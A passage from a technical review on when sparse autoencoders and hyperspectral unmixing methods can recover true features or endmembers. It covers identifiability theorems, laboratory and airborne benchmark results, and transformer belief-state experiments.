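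This proof needs linearly independent atoms. *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) removes that restriction by minimising a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values plus the logarithm of the dictionary's volume. It requires a stronger condition on how widely the coefficients spread. If the nonzero coefficients are placed at random and have Gaussian values, a constant times (K²/d)·log(K²/d) samples are enough to recover K atoms in d dimensions. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, that is about 218,000 samples times the constant. Having more atoms than dimensions therefore does not by itself prevent recovery. But SAEs do not minimise this objective, and real features do not occur at random.

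### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues instead study when two training runs of an SAE will agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independently trained copies have almost the same atoms and give each activation almost the same code, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. An SAE can meet this definition even if its atoms are not the true features.

Two copies of an SAE can have identical atoms and still compute different codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with four atoms in one plane. Any vector in that plane can be written as a combination of either the first two atoms or the last two, so the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes the codes, can use either pair without changing the reconstruction. The construction is extreme because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, where k is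 the number of active atoms allowed. It does not show that trained SAEs have dictionaries like this.

Their positive result replaces restricted isometry with a weaker condition. Approximate restricted isometry (aRIP) applies the same inequality only to sets of atoms that the SAE uses on real inputs. For any two activations that occur, it covers the atoms active in either one. The theorem also requires:

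- **Varied company.** For every atom, there are two activations whose only shared active atom is that one.
- **Varied amounts.** When a given set of k atoms is active, their coefficients vary in all k dimensions.
- **Low error.** Every reconstruction error is below a limit that depends on the other conditions.

The proof matches the two dictionaries in four steps.

1. Activations with the same k active atoms in the first SAE lie close to a k-dimensional subspace. Because their coefficients vary enough, some set of k atoms in the second SAE must span nearly the same subspace.
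2. Take two such sets in the first SAE that share only atom i. Their counterparts in the second SAE must also share exactly one atom, and it must point almost along atom i or directly opposite.
3. Repeating this for every atom gives a one-to-one matching.
4. Once the atoms match, aRIP forces the codes to match as well.

Let ε be the largest reconstruction error, and let ζ measure how much the coefficients vary. Matched atoms then differ by at most

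2(1 + 2/α) · 2√k · ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

The bound on the codes also goes to zero as ε does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied amounts was too weak, and they strengthened it. The Lean proof covers the matching argument, and a written proof connects that argument to the new assumption.

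The limit on the error is very strict:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

For activations of length one and 40 active atoms, the theorem applies only when the error is at most about 0.007, whatever the values of δ and ζ. The typical error in the experiments on real activations was between 0.38 and 0.49. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that these SAEs are stable, though it identifies properties that should help.

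### What the changes achieved

The TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients. Nelson and colleagues changed it in three ways. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one atom can represent two opposite directions. A penalty based on aRIP pushes the 2k atoms that respond most strongly to an activation towards being perpendicular to one another. A multistep encoder refines each code five times instead of computing it in one pass. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) has the first two changes, and iSAE-ME has all three.

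They tested each version with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active, on three kinds of 768-dimensional data. The first came from a known dictionary of random directions, and the others were activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Each cell below gives the mean squared error, the average similarity of matched atoms between runs, and the code overlap, which is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

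| Version | Random dictionary | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 / 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.166 / 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.217 / 0.84 / 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 / 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.177 / 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.235 / 0.86 / 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.318 / 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.179 / 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.237 / 0.85 / 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.148 / 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.191 / 0.81 / 0.36 |

The results for the random dictionary fit the theory well. AbsTopK made the atoms stable but left the codes unstable, and the multistep encoder nearly eliminated both the error and the disagreement. On real activations, iSAE-ME again had the lowest error but also the least code overlap. AbsTopK alone gave the most stable codes on Pythia. The aRIP penalty made codes more stable only on DINOv2.

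Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Alternatively, real activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case many different dictionaries could approximate them about equally well.

The penalty did make codes less ambiguous on Pythia when the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that builds each code by adding one atom at a time. The overlap between runs was 0.47 with iSAE dictionaries and 0.40 with AbsTopK dictionaries, although the iSAE atoms matched slightly less well.

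In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder can limit recovery even when the atoms are right. They generated 768-dimensional data from known dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, with about 60 active at a time. When all atoms were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered the smallest dictionary almost perfectly. Solving for each code separately then raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.86 to 0.95. With about 9,200 atoms, the SAE had learned mostly wrong directions, and better codes for them did not help. By solving for each code separately throughout training and making some other changes, they recovered nearly all the atoms and coefficients in all 16 settings.

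### Tight scattering

The conditions above are sufficient, so recovery might still succeed when they are not met. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for data of the form x = As, where the columns of A are linearly independent and there are fewer sources s than data dimensions. The result therefore does not cover overcomplete features.

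The theorem concerns a nonnegative affine autoencoder, whose hidden layer has more units than the data have dimensions. The network computes z = W₁x + b₁, where every entry of z must be nonnegative, and must rebuild x exactly as W₂z + b₂. Among all such networks, the optimal one minimises

average ‖z‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

In the optimal network, each hidden unit depends on at most one source and each source has at least one unit, if and only if the sources are tightly scattered with respect to A. To check this, subtract each source's mean, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The hull of the resulting source vectors must contain the ellipsoid

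vᵀF⁻¹v = 1, where F = λG(AᵀA)G − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ,

and touch it only along the coordinate axes. Here Σ is the covariance of the sources, and G is a diagonal matrix that makes each diagonal entry of F equal to the square of that source's lowest value.

Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1, and the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors. The ellipsoid is then a circle of radius one. If the sources reach all four combinations of their extremes, their hull is a square that contains the circle, and the network separates the sources. If each source reaches its extremes only when the other is zero, the hull is a diamond that cuts into the circle, and the network mixes them.

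The directions of the features matter here, unlike in noiseless volume minimisation, because the penalty on the weights depends on the angles between the columns of A. Dorrell and colleagues show one set of sources that the network separates when the columns are perpendicular but mixes when they are tilted, and another for which the reverse holds. A necessary condition is therefore specific to its method, and if the condition fails, another criterion may still recover the sources from the same data.

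### Other recovery theorems for SAEs

Three recent papers address the overcomplete case. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) considers features that rarely occur together, and does not assume that their number is known. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) studies when the best SAE returns the true features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) considers dictionaries of different sizes, including ones that are too small. Its theorems use the lower half of restricted isometry, which prevents different sparse codes from having nearly the same reconstruction.

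| Result | Active features | Feature directions | Company | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A small, fixed maximum | Nearly perpendicular | Of the samples with one feature, far fewer than 1/√n contain any given other, for n features | Directions are almost unique, except that one feature may split into several |
| Cui and colleagues | Almost never more than one | No two at an acute angle | Features occur independently | The best SAE is unique and returns the true features |
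| Peng and colleagues, exact data | At most K | Lower restricted isometry | Every set of K features occurs, with varied amounts | No other dictionary is as economical |
| Peng and colleagues, approximate data | Exactly K | Lower restricted isometry | Of the samples with one feature, at least a fixed share lack any given other | A large enough dictionary recovers the most common features |

For 4,096 features, the threshold of 1/√n is about 1.6%. If 40 of them were active at random in each sample, a given feature would appear in about 1% of the samples where any other was active, which is not far below the threshold. Related features would often exceed it. When Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold of 1/√256, or about 6%.

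Cui and colleagues assume conditions much further from those of a typical SAE. No more than 2d directions in d dimensions can all avoid acute angles with one another, so their theorem covers at most 1,536 features in 768 dimensions. In their limit, almost every active sample is also pure, so the result is close to separability. They illustrate failure with two features that point in opposite directions and have amounts 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE returns 0.2 and zero, but no method could do better from that activation alone, because amounts of 0.2 and zero produce the same vector.

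The exact theorem of Peng and colleagues gives a strong form of uniqueness. No dictionary that reproduces the activations can use fewer active atoms, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active atoms for some input. However, 4,096 features can form more than 10^96 sets of 40, too many for any data set to include.

Their approximate theorem is more practical. It guarantees recovery of any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of m atoms recovers at least on the order of √m features. This guarantee is weak for a large dictionary, although in their simulations SAEs recovered many more features.

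A further theorem covers hierarchies, such as a network in which rabbit never occurs without fur. The two directions are then ambiguous, because for any λ ≥ 0

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁),

where a₁ is fur and a₂ is rabbit. Both versions have the same active features in every sample. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough SAE can recover when each common feature is present, even though the data do not fix the rabbit direction. This is enough to detect a rabbit but not to know which direction to add when steering the model.

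Their theory predicts that larger SAEs keep the common features found by smaller ones. For two text-embedding models, about 70% of the atoms in 4,096-atom SAEs had a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 atoms. This supports the prediction, but a frequent combination of features could also persist across those sizes.

### Absence and varied company

Sparse coding and simplex unmixing both require features to be absent often enough and to occur in varied combinations. The sufficiently scattered condition requires, for each feature, samples that lack it and mix the others in varied ways. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires two activations that share exactly one atom, so every other atom must be absent from at least one of them. Neither result requires a pure sample, but both fail if one feature never occurs without another, such as rabbit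 without fur.

Random sparsity would easily supply this variety. If 40 of 4,096 atoms were active at random, about 69% of the pairs of activations containing a given atom would have no other active atom in common. But a single atom that is active on every input would break the condition for all the others, since any two activations would share it. The dominant directions that Delisle and Tan found in language models could produce such atoms. The SAE's offset b could account for a constant contribution from such a direction, but a contribution that varies across inputs would need an atom unless the analyst removed the direction before training.

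## Field record: what remote sensing found in practice

Recovery theorems depend on conditions that analysts can rarely check, so remote sensing researchers have also tested unmixing directly, on samples with known ingredients and on aerial images with prepared reference answers.

### Mixtures weighed in a laboratory

In *A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Unmixing for Intimate Mixtures*, Koirala, Das and colleagues prepared 325 mixtures of five powders: kaolin, roof clay, red clay, a mixed clay and calcium hydroxide. Most mixtures contained three or four powders. They weighed the powders in steps of one-seventh to make 10-gram samples, then rotated each bottle for five minutes. They scanned the mixtures and the five pure powders with two handheld spectrometers and two hyperspectral cameras, then used eight methods to estimate the pure spectra and each powder's share from the scans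 alone.

Remote sensing researchers usually score an estimated spectrum by its spectral angle, the angle between it and the true spectrum when both are treated as vectors. Vertex component analysis (VCA) looks for pure samples, which these data contain, so it should do well. Its average error was 0.9° to 2.1°. The estimated shares of each powder were much less accurate, with root-mean-square errors from 12.6 to 57 percentage points, depending on the method and the instrument. Guessing 20% of every powder in every sample would give an error of about 21 points, if the powders have similar densities. Roughly half of the 32 combinations of method and instrument did no better than that.

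Good corners therefore do not guarantee good shares. On one camera, a method called NMF-QMV had the best shares of all eight methods, even though it had the worst spectra of the four methods scored on them.

The spectral angle also ignores brightness. One autoencoder had the smallest angle on one spectrometer, 0.55°, although its reflectances were far from the true values. Cosine similarity, the usual score for matching SAE atoms, likewise ignores length. This is harmless in a direction dictionary, where an atom's length is arbitrary, but in a point dictionary cosine similarity can give a high score to a corner at the wrong distance from the origin.

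Miniature landscapes provide a second test with known proportions. Garrett, Vishnu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies*, ran 12 variants of unmixing on two laboratory scenes made of materials such as leaves, moss, sticks and pebbles. They scored each map by its overlap with the true one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. In the simpler scene, no variant reached 0.5 for pebbles. The variants usually erred by giving pixels small shares of materials they did not contain. Garrett and colleagues note that methods that penalise small shares, the obvious remedy, have tended to do worse in comparisons.

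### Light that strikes several grains

The clays were hard to unmix because light bounces between grains before it reaches the sensor. The multilinear model, which Gimenez Zapiola and colleagues describe, shows the effect in one line. Let m be the average albedo of the grains in one wavelength band, weighted by their shares, where albedo is the fraction of light that a grain scatters instead of absorbing. Let P be the probability that the light goes on to strike another grain. The reflectance is then

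y = (1 − P)m / (1 − Pm).

When P = 0.5, two powders with albedos of 0.8 and 0.2 reflect 67% and 11% of the light on their own. An even mixture reflects 33%, less than the average of the two, so a linear method estimates that it is 40% bright powder and 60% dark.

The best-known remedy is the Hapke model, a physical theory that converts reflectances to albedos, which do mix linearly. In the Antwerp study, it had a larger error than plain linear unmixing on three instruments and about the same error on the fourth. Koirala and colleagues point out that the model assumes grains are spherical, are larger than the wavelength of the light, and scatter light evenly in all directions. Natural grains are irregular and vary widely in size. The multilinear model estimated the shares most accurately on two instruments but had an error of 32 points on another. Bilinear models, which account for light that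 bounces twice, add a term for each pair of materials, and Gimenez Zapiola and colleagues warn that these faint terms are easy to confuse with shadows.

An MLP layer can likewise place mixtures of two features on a curve instead of the straight line between them. Hapke's optical model does not apply there, but a researcher can read the network's nonlinear function from its weights, whereas a geologist has to guess the properties of the mineral grains.

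### Reference maps for airborne scenes

Most unmixing papers test their methods on a few airborne images. Samson shows soil, trees and water, and Jasper Ridge adds a road. Urban covers part of a Texas town, and Cuprite is a mineral-rich site in Nevada. Zhu (2017), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing*, explains how to make reference answers for such scenes:

1. Decide which materials are present, from earlier papers and from looking at the image.
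2. Choose a spectrum for each material, either from a pixel that looks pure or, for Cuprite, from the US Geological Survey's spectral library.
3. Compute the shares by constrained least squares, because nobody can judge by eye whether a pixel is 30% or 40% grass.
4. Compare the maps with published figures and with one's own understanding of the scene, and adjust them if necessary.

Step 3 assumes the linear mixing model that the reference is supposed to test. If an airborne pixel behaved like the even mixture of powders above, its reference share would be 40%, and a correct estimate of 50% would be scored as an error of ten percentage points. A method that finds the reference spectra and uses the same least-squares step also reproduces the reference shares automatically.

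Garrett and colleagues treat the labels as a record of how a human analyst unmixed the scene. In *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023), Rasti and colleagues avoided Samson and Jasper Ridge because the abundances are synthetic. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), a review, also treats true abundance maps as unavailable and compares the estimates with a picture of the scene. But *Polyhedral Unmixing* (2026) still calls the labels for Samson, Jasper Ridge and Urban ground truths.

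The references also change from paper to paper. Zouaoui, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2022), in *Entropic Descent Archetypal Analysis for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, picked a different Samson reference from an earlier study because its maps had sharper details. They compared six methods, with these results:

| Scene | Endmember error, best to worst method | Abundance error, best to worst method |
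|---|---|---|
| Samson, 3 materials | 1.3° to 7.1° | 4 to 11 points |
| Jasper Ridge, 4 materials | 3.2° to 21.8° | 7 to 21 points |
| Urban, 4 materials | 3.9° to 26.7° | 8 to 26 points |
| Urban, 6 materials | 8.6° to 30.2° | 14 to 23 points |

Much of the disagreement at Jasper Ridge came from the road. Two archetypal methods came within 8° of its reference spectrum and the other four missed it by 20° to 46°, so at least some of the methods had found something other than the road. Errors in the reference could change a close ranking, but they are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

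### Scenes without pure pixels

Rasti and colleagues measured the value of pure pixels using simulated scenes with known answers and moderate noise. VCA's average error was 0.53° in a scene of nine materials with pure pixels and 4.70° in a scene of six materials without any. The two scenes differed in other ways too, but methods that shrink the simplex around the data were more accurate in the second scene. The error of NMF-QMV fell from 1.07° in the first scene to 0.45° in the second, and that of MiSiCNet, a neural network with a similar penalty, fell from 2.98° to 0.87°. The theory does not guarantee results this good, because the second scene apparently had only two pixels on the faces of the simplex, and the sufficiently scattered condition requires at least five on each face when there are six materials.

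The same two methods did badly on other scenes. Garrett and colleagues counted an endmember as missed if a method's error was more than ten degrees above the smallest error for that endmember. Over eight scenes with 36 endmembers, NMF-QMV missed 22 and MiSiCNet missed 26, more than any other method in the comparison. Methods that built endmembers from observed pixels missed between one and nine, even though in theory they cannot reach a corner outside the data.

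One likely reason is the weight on the volume penalty. Rasti and colleagues note that this weight is hard to choose on real scenes because nobody can compute the error in the shares. Zouaoui and colleagues give another reason for NMF-QMV, which is that it works in a compressed space and can return spectra with negative reflectances.

The same problem would arise in activations if a feature never occurred alone. Volume penalties can also be applied to activations if the features are few and linearly independent, but the penalty weight would be just as hard to choose.

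### One material with many spectra

Grass in shade, dry grass and grass seen through haze have different spectra, so a single corner cannot represent grass. Remote sensing researchers call this endmember variability. Zouaoui and colleagues attribute VCA's average error of 26.7° on the four-material version of Urban to this variability, because VCA represents each material by one pixel. Their archetypal method, which averages several pixels, had an error of 5.4°.

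The established remedy is to represent each material by a set of spectra, called an endmember bundle. For each pixel, an algorithm called MESMA tries every combination of one spectrum per material and keeps the best-fitting combination. With four materials and ten spectra each, that means 10,000 fits per pixel, or about 940 million for the Urban image. Faster versions prune the bundles or use an approximate search.

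Other methods give each pixel its own brightness factor, or scale all spectra to the same length. This takes little computation and handles differences in illumination, but Rasti and colleagues warn that it can merge materials whose spectra differ mainly by a scale factor, such as trees and grass.

A feature whose vector changes with context would cause the same problem in a network. A group of atoms could serve as its bundle, but MESMA could not feasibly test every combination for 40 active features with ten versions each. The researcher would also have no labelled examples of pure features to build the groups from.

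### Counting the materials

Nearly every method needs the number of endmembers in advance. For Urban, Zhu provides references with four, five and six materials, because one analyst may label as asphalt road what another splits into asphalt and soil. For Cuprite, published counts include 10, 12 and 14 minerals. In Zhu's tests on Urban, switching from the four-material reference to the five-material one lowered a sparse factorisation method's average error from 13° to 5.5° but raised VCA's from 22° to 30°.

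Statistical estimators do little to settle the number of endmembers. Gimenez Zapiola and colleagues report that some estimators based on information theory overestimate it on real data, and Garrett and colleagues find that different techniques generally disagree.

Garrett and colleagues instead arrange the endmembers in a tree. Each branch splits a material in two, and the shares of the two parts add up to the share of the whole. When they allowed two more endmembers than the labels contained, the number missed over the eight scenes fell from four to one. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, since extra candidates give each label more chances of a match. But the extra endmembers clearly helped in one miniature scene. The method mixed up moss, sticks and shadow when it had four endmembers, and gave shadow a separate endmember when it had six. Training is slow, taking about three hours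 on Samson, which has only 9,025 pixels, and more than a day on a scene of Washington, DC.

The equivalent mistake for a network is choosing a dictionary of the wrong size. Adding atoms is as easy as adding endmembers, and a tree could record which atoms split from which, but researchers would have no list of labelled materials to help them choose which level of the tree to use.

### Outliers and near-duplicates

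Suppose the true corners are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), thousands of pixels fill the triangle, and a faulty detector puts one pixel at (1, 1). The hull of the data is now a square, and the smallest triangles that enclose it have four times the true area.

In the Urban image, shadows are extreme pixels, though shadow is not a material. With six endmembers, most of the methods that Garrett and colleagues tested used one for shadow and failed to find the metal.

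SISAL, a minimum-volume algorithm, has a robust penalty for outliers. It allows negative shares but charges for them, by minimising

log(volume) + λ · (total size of all negative shares).

The true triangle gives the faulty pixel a share of −1 in one corner, which adds a penalty of λ. Moving the long edge outwards reduces this penalty but increases the volume, and for λ below 1 the move never lowers the objective. If λ is too small, however, the triangle also cuts off genuine pixels. In simulations by Rasti and colleagues, SISAL's error was 2.3° in the scene without pure pixels and 9.3° in the scene with them.

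Very large activation values in language models could stretch a fitted simplex in the same way. The penalty would work on them too, but a researcher would first need to check whether the network uses these values, since an extreme activation is not necessarily a fault.

Two corners can also lie so close together that noise hides the difference. Cuprite contains several varieties of kaolinite with almost the same spectrum, which is one reason analysts disagree about the number of minerals. By contrast, Rasti and colleagues built one of their test libraries so that no two spectra were closer than 4.4°. An error as large as the angle between two spectra can cause analysts to mistake one mineral for the other, and the five methods in Zhu's comparison had errors of 3.9° to 6.4° for two of the kaolinite varieties.

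Analysts usually merge near-duplicate spectra or prune the library. This makes the remaining shares more reliable, but it loses the distinction between the near-duplicates and can remove a material that is present. Merging would work equally well for two atoms with almost the same direction, but it could lose a distinction that the network uses.

### Runs that disagree

Unmixing autoencoders use their decoder weights as the endmember spectra. Like archetypal analysis, they can give different answers from different starting points. Rasti and colleagues repeated each simulation ten times. In the nine-material scene, the error of one convolutional autoencoder averaged 4.63° with a standard deviation of 0.95°, while VCA's error varied by only 0.04°. In the scene without pure pixels, the error of ADMMNet, a network whose layers are modelled on the steps of an optimisation algorithm, averaged 8.1°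 and varied by 3.6°.

Many researchers initialize these networks with VCA's endmembers. This gives more consistent results across runs, but the runs may all reproduce VCA's errors, especially when there are no pure pixels.

Zouaoui and colleagues run archetypal analysis from 50 random starts, keep the runs whose reconstruction error is within 5% of the best, and select the one whose endmembers are least alike. On the six-material version of Urban, this gave an average endmember error of 8.6°. An older archetypal algorithm without the selection step had an error of 15.1° and missed both metal and dirt. Using fewer than 50 runs gave noticeably worse results. Several runs fitted the data almost equally well, so choosing between them required the further assumption that real materials look different from one another.

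The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights, and the same selection rule could work for SAEs. But 50 runs on Urban take 75 seconds, whereas training 50 large SAEs would take a lot of compute. Related features in a network may well also resemble one another.

### Checks from outside the data

Remote sensing analysts can test an endmember against evidence they did not use in the fit. The simplest test is whether its spectrum is physically possible. NMF-QMV's spectra contain negative reflectances, so they are wrong even when the reconstruction is good.

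An analyst can also compare an estimated spectrum with a library of spectra measured from known minerals, or search the library for the few spectra that best explain each pixel. Rasti and colleagues explain that measuring a library is slow and expensive, and that its spectra often don't match the image because the instrument, light or atmosphere was different. In their test on Cuprite, library-based methods produced the maps that looked most like the geological reference map. Two of the three methods did less well on the mineral chalcedony, and the researchers suspect that its library spectrum didn't match the one on the ground.

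As a last resort, geologists can visit a site, collect rock from the area a pixel covers and analyse it. Researchers could do these checks more often than they do. Gimenez Zapiola and colleagues found few studies that test their assumptions on data or estimate their uncertainty.

Activations have no equivalent of the spectral library. Nobody has measured the vector for "rabbit" independently of the network, and no physical law rules out particular entries. Inspecting the inputs that activate an atom is more like looking at the aerial photograph than analysing the rock. Experiments on the network are a better substitute for a field visit. A researcher can add a rabbit to an image or remove one and see which coefficients change, or alter an activation and observe the output.

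With four endmembers, the method of Garrett and colleagues returned an endmember that best matched the moss label in the miniature scene, but its spectrum was much darker than any of the reference spectra because it was mostly shadow. The researchers could see this because they had independently measured reference spectra for the scene. Someone with only a map of where the endmember occurred might have accepted it as moss.

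## Controlled experiments where the true structure is known

Remote sensing researchers can weigh the powders in a mixture before they scan it. Interpretability researchers can similarly generate the text a network trains on, or generate artificial activations directly. They then know which quantities produced the data and can compare them with a method's output.

### Beliefs that fill a simplex

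The clearest case of a simplex inside a network comes from small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best prediction requires keeping a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state η. After token x it becomes

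η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j, and 1 is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities sum to one. Since they are also nonnegative, the belief states of a three-state process lie in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about the hidden state.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a three-state process called Mess3. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The process then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. If an observer starts out considering the three states equally likely and sees an A, the probability they assign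 to state A rises to 85%. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty in each state.

To look for this triangle in the network, the researchers computed the true belief for every input and used linear regression to map activations to beliefs. Each activation was a list of 64 numbers, and the regression mapped these to points that closely reproduced the fractal. It still worked on held-out inputs when they fitted it to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

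The second process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. No single layer represented their simplex well, but the combined activations of all the layers did. An analyst who unmixes one layer at a time could therefore miss a simplex that the network represents across layers.

Shai and colleagues used the true beliefs to fit every map, so their experiments show that the simplex is present but not that an analyst could find it without knowing those beliefs. Mess3 should be an easy case once the analyst has found the right plane. Four identical letters in a row raise the belief in one state to 98.9%, so the data contain almost pure samples of all three states. Finding the two-dimensional plane in 64 dimensions is harder.

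Even when fitted to the true beliefs, regression can find a plane that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same trained network. Ordinary regression reconstructed the beliefs with a mean squared error of 0.000095, but changing the activations within the plane it found barely affected the network's predictions. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, had an error 42 times as large, yet moving activations within its plane changed the predictions almost exactly as the new beliefs implied.

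The explanation lies in the weight that regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, σ² is its variance and n is the number of samples. With λ = 0, a direction that hardly varies gets a large weight if it has even a slight covariance with the belief. The unused plane had a variance of about 0.00000001, against 5.1 for the plane from ridge regression. This is encouraging for blind unmixing, which usually starts by keeping the directions of greatest variance. But Emneby and colleagues chose λ by comparing the altered predictions with the correct ones, so their remedy also needed the answer.

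The network's beliefs may also differ slightly from the ideal ones. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original study, and the error in the reconstructed beliefs kept falling. In one run ten times longer still, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute the ideal beliefs exactly, so it may represent a slightly different variable instead. A method that recovered that variable perfectly would still have a small error when measured against the ideal beliefs.

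### Several beliefs at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes. Three were versions of Mess3. The other two were Bloch Walks, whose beliefs also vary in two dimensions but do not fill a simplex. Each token encoded one output from every process, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, and the data did not label a token's five parts.

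A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only ten to track each process separately. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with 135 for an ideal joint representation. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions behaved similarly. The two main dimensions of each process were nearly orthogonal to those of the others.

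Activations in this network are therefore a sum of several parts, so fitting one simplex to them would fail. The three Mess3 triangles alone add up to a six-dimensional shape with 27 corners, while a six-dimensional simplex has only seven. However, triangles in independent planes are a favourable case for the uniqueness theorems on Minkowski sums.

The separation depends partly on how long the networks train. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, beliefs about the five processes became correlated, and tracking them separately lost information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, but with enough noise, the activations later spread into more dimensions.

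The analysis again relied on knowing the processes, since the researchers found the plane for one process by varying its outputs while holding the other four fixed. They conclude that finding such planes without this knowledge will require new tools.

### A blind search for five components

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, attempted that search on a small transformer trained on the same kind of data. The method has three steps:

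1. Train an SAE with 256 atoms on the activations of a layer.
2. Group atoms whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace.
3. Fit simplexes with different numbers of corners to each group's share of the reconstruction, using AANet, a neural network version of archetypal analysis. Choose the number after which extra corners bring little improvement.

For the groups that matched Mess3 processes, the third step found the correct number of corners, three. At the best setting, five of the six groups each matched a different process, and the sixth was noise. Levinson scored each match by the share of variance in the true beliefs that a linear regression on the group explained on held-out data (R²). The scores were 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the Mess3 processes and 0.55 and 0.58 for the Bloch Walks, with a mean of 0.61.

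This is much stronger evidence for blind discovery than a map fitted to known beliefs, because the true beliefs were not used to form the groups. But on average 39% of the variance in the beliefs remains unexplained, and for one Mess3 process 69% does. The network may have encoded some beliefs poorly, the SAE may have lost them, or the grouping may have divided them wrongly. A regression from the full activations to the same beliefs would help separate these causes by showing how much information was available to the SAE.

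The score is also weak evidence that the fitted corners are correct, because linear regression can stretch, shift or rotate its inputs. An inflated or upside-down triangle would predict the beliefs as well as the true one. A direct test would compare the fitted corners with the activations that the network produces when it is nearly certain of a hidden state. Two of the five recovered components have no true corners, so their scores can only measure whether the method found the right subspace.

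The mean of 0.61 comes from the best setting in a search over layers, sparsity levels and numbers of groups. An analyst could not rank settings by their R² with the true beliefs on a real network. Levinson also gives no score for random groups of atoms in this experiment. That comparison matters because the components overlapped. Every projection that clearly showed one component also separated the tokens of at least one other. Levinson then applied the method to the language model Gemma-2-9B, where no true beliefs were available.

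### Curved shapes in known subspaces

Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. The shapes were six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms per sample.

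They say that an SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of atoms can reconstruct every point on it, with no more atoms than the dimensions the shape occupies. A circle should therefore need two atoms. The outcome depended on the number of active atoms:

- **Shattering.** With too few active atoms, the SAE used different atoms for different parts of a shape and shared them among unrelated shapes.
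- **Capture.** In an intermediate range, a compact group of atoms spanned each shape's subspace. The score for this was highest at about four active atoms.
- **Dilution.** With too many, a large number of redundant atoms responded to each point, and no compact group accounted for the shape.

Even the best setting could not reconstruct the samples exactly, because four shapes together occupy between ten and eleven dimensions on average, and four atoms generally cannot reproduce their sum. The definition is also strict for SAEs with nonnegative coefficients, because two atoms can cover only a wedge of a plane, and a circle centred on zero needs at least three.

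Bhalla and colleagues scored capture by comparing the reconstructions with each shape's true contribution, which is unknown in a real model. But they grouped the atoms without using the true contributions, by fitting a model of which atoms tend to switch on together or exclude one another, after allowing for how often each atom is active. The resulting groups matched the true shapes, and decoding each group reproduced all eight types. The groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active atoms, which was not the setting with the best capture.

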